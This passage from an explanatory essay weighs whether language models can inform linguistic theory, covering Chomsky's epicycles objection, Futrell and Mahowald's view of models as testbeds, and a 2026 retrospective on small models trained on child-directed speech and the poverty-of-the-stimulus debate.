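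One reply is that a system can work without explaining anything. Futrell and Mahowald object that discarding linguistic theory would leave no clear way to ask why human languages are the way they are. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to Piantadosi by Jordan Kodner and colleagues, also points to the difficulty of generalising from limited experience. A model trained on trillions of words has not had to overcome the same difficulty as a child.

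Chomsky takes the opposite position. Salhan quotes him as saying that, in principle, language models "can tell us nothing about language". Futrell and Mahowald explain the reasoning by analogy with epicycles, the circles upon circles Ptolemy used to describe the planets' movements. With enough circles, astronomers could fit any path, so they couldn't learn from a good fit why planets move as they do. Likewise, if a neural network can approximate any pattern, its success with English is not evidence about how language works.

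This argument is sound for what a network could represent with unlimited resources, but weaker for what a network learns from a limited amount of text. GPT-2 learned English more easily than the altered versions of English that Kallini and colleagues created, so its success depends on the pattern it has to learn.

Salhan also describes Danny Fox and Roni Katzir's objection that a theory of language needs explicit notions such as the phrase and logical entailment, which language models lack. Katzir had already rejected Piantadosi's claim in 2023. Using probes and interventions, researchers have found information about sentence structure inside models and shown that some of it affects the output, which partly answers the objection. But they had to extract that information, and the resulting description resembles a theory, whereas the billions of weights do not.

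Futrell and Mahowald take a position between these two. They argue that language models are useful for testing linguistic theory, not as a replacement for it, and as working examples of how grammar could emerge from use. For instance, researchers can remove a construction from a model's training text, which would be unethical to do with a child. The model doesn't have to be like a child in every way, as long as the claim about learning is general enough to be tested on a model.

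That condition is easier to meet for some claims than for others. A single successful model can refute a claim about all possible learners, as the question-formation experiments showed. A model can show how children acquire a rule only if it also resembles children in the relevant ways, and Bazin and colleagues doubt that current models do. Their retrospective, published in September 2026, compares studies that trained models on up to 100 million words. None of the models consistently reached human accuracy. On BLiMP, the best came within three percentage points of the 88.6% average for individual people, but the models did much worse on the constructions at the centre of the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. For example, models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children scored little above chance on questions that apply to both halves of a coordinated phrase.

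Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but that the models' failures don't prove it right, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed. They also question whether the training text is realistic. Only about 10% of the text used to train GPT-BERT's winning version was speech to children, and a 2025 winner used none.

Their broader claim is that models and children learn in fundamentally different ways. They argue that if models learned as children do, making the training text more like a child's experience should affect the results, but it makes no consistent difference. This inference is less secure, because researchers disagree about how much children themselves depend on speech addressed to them, and in some communities, such as the Tsimane of Bolivia, children hear very little of it. The tests may also be too insensitive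 to detect an effect, as they were in the feedback experiment, where training changed the models' output but not their scores on minimal pairs. Frank's finding that children's learning accelerates is more direct evidence of a difference, because it compares how children and models improve with experience.
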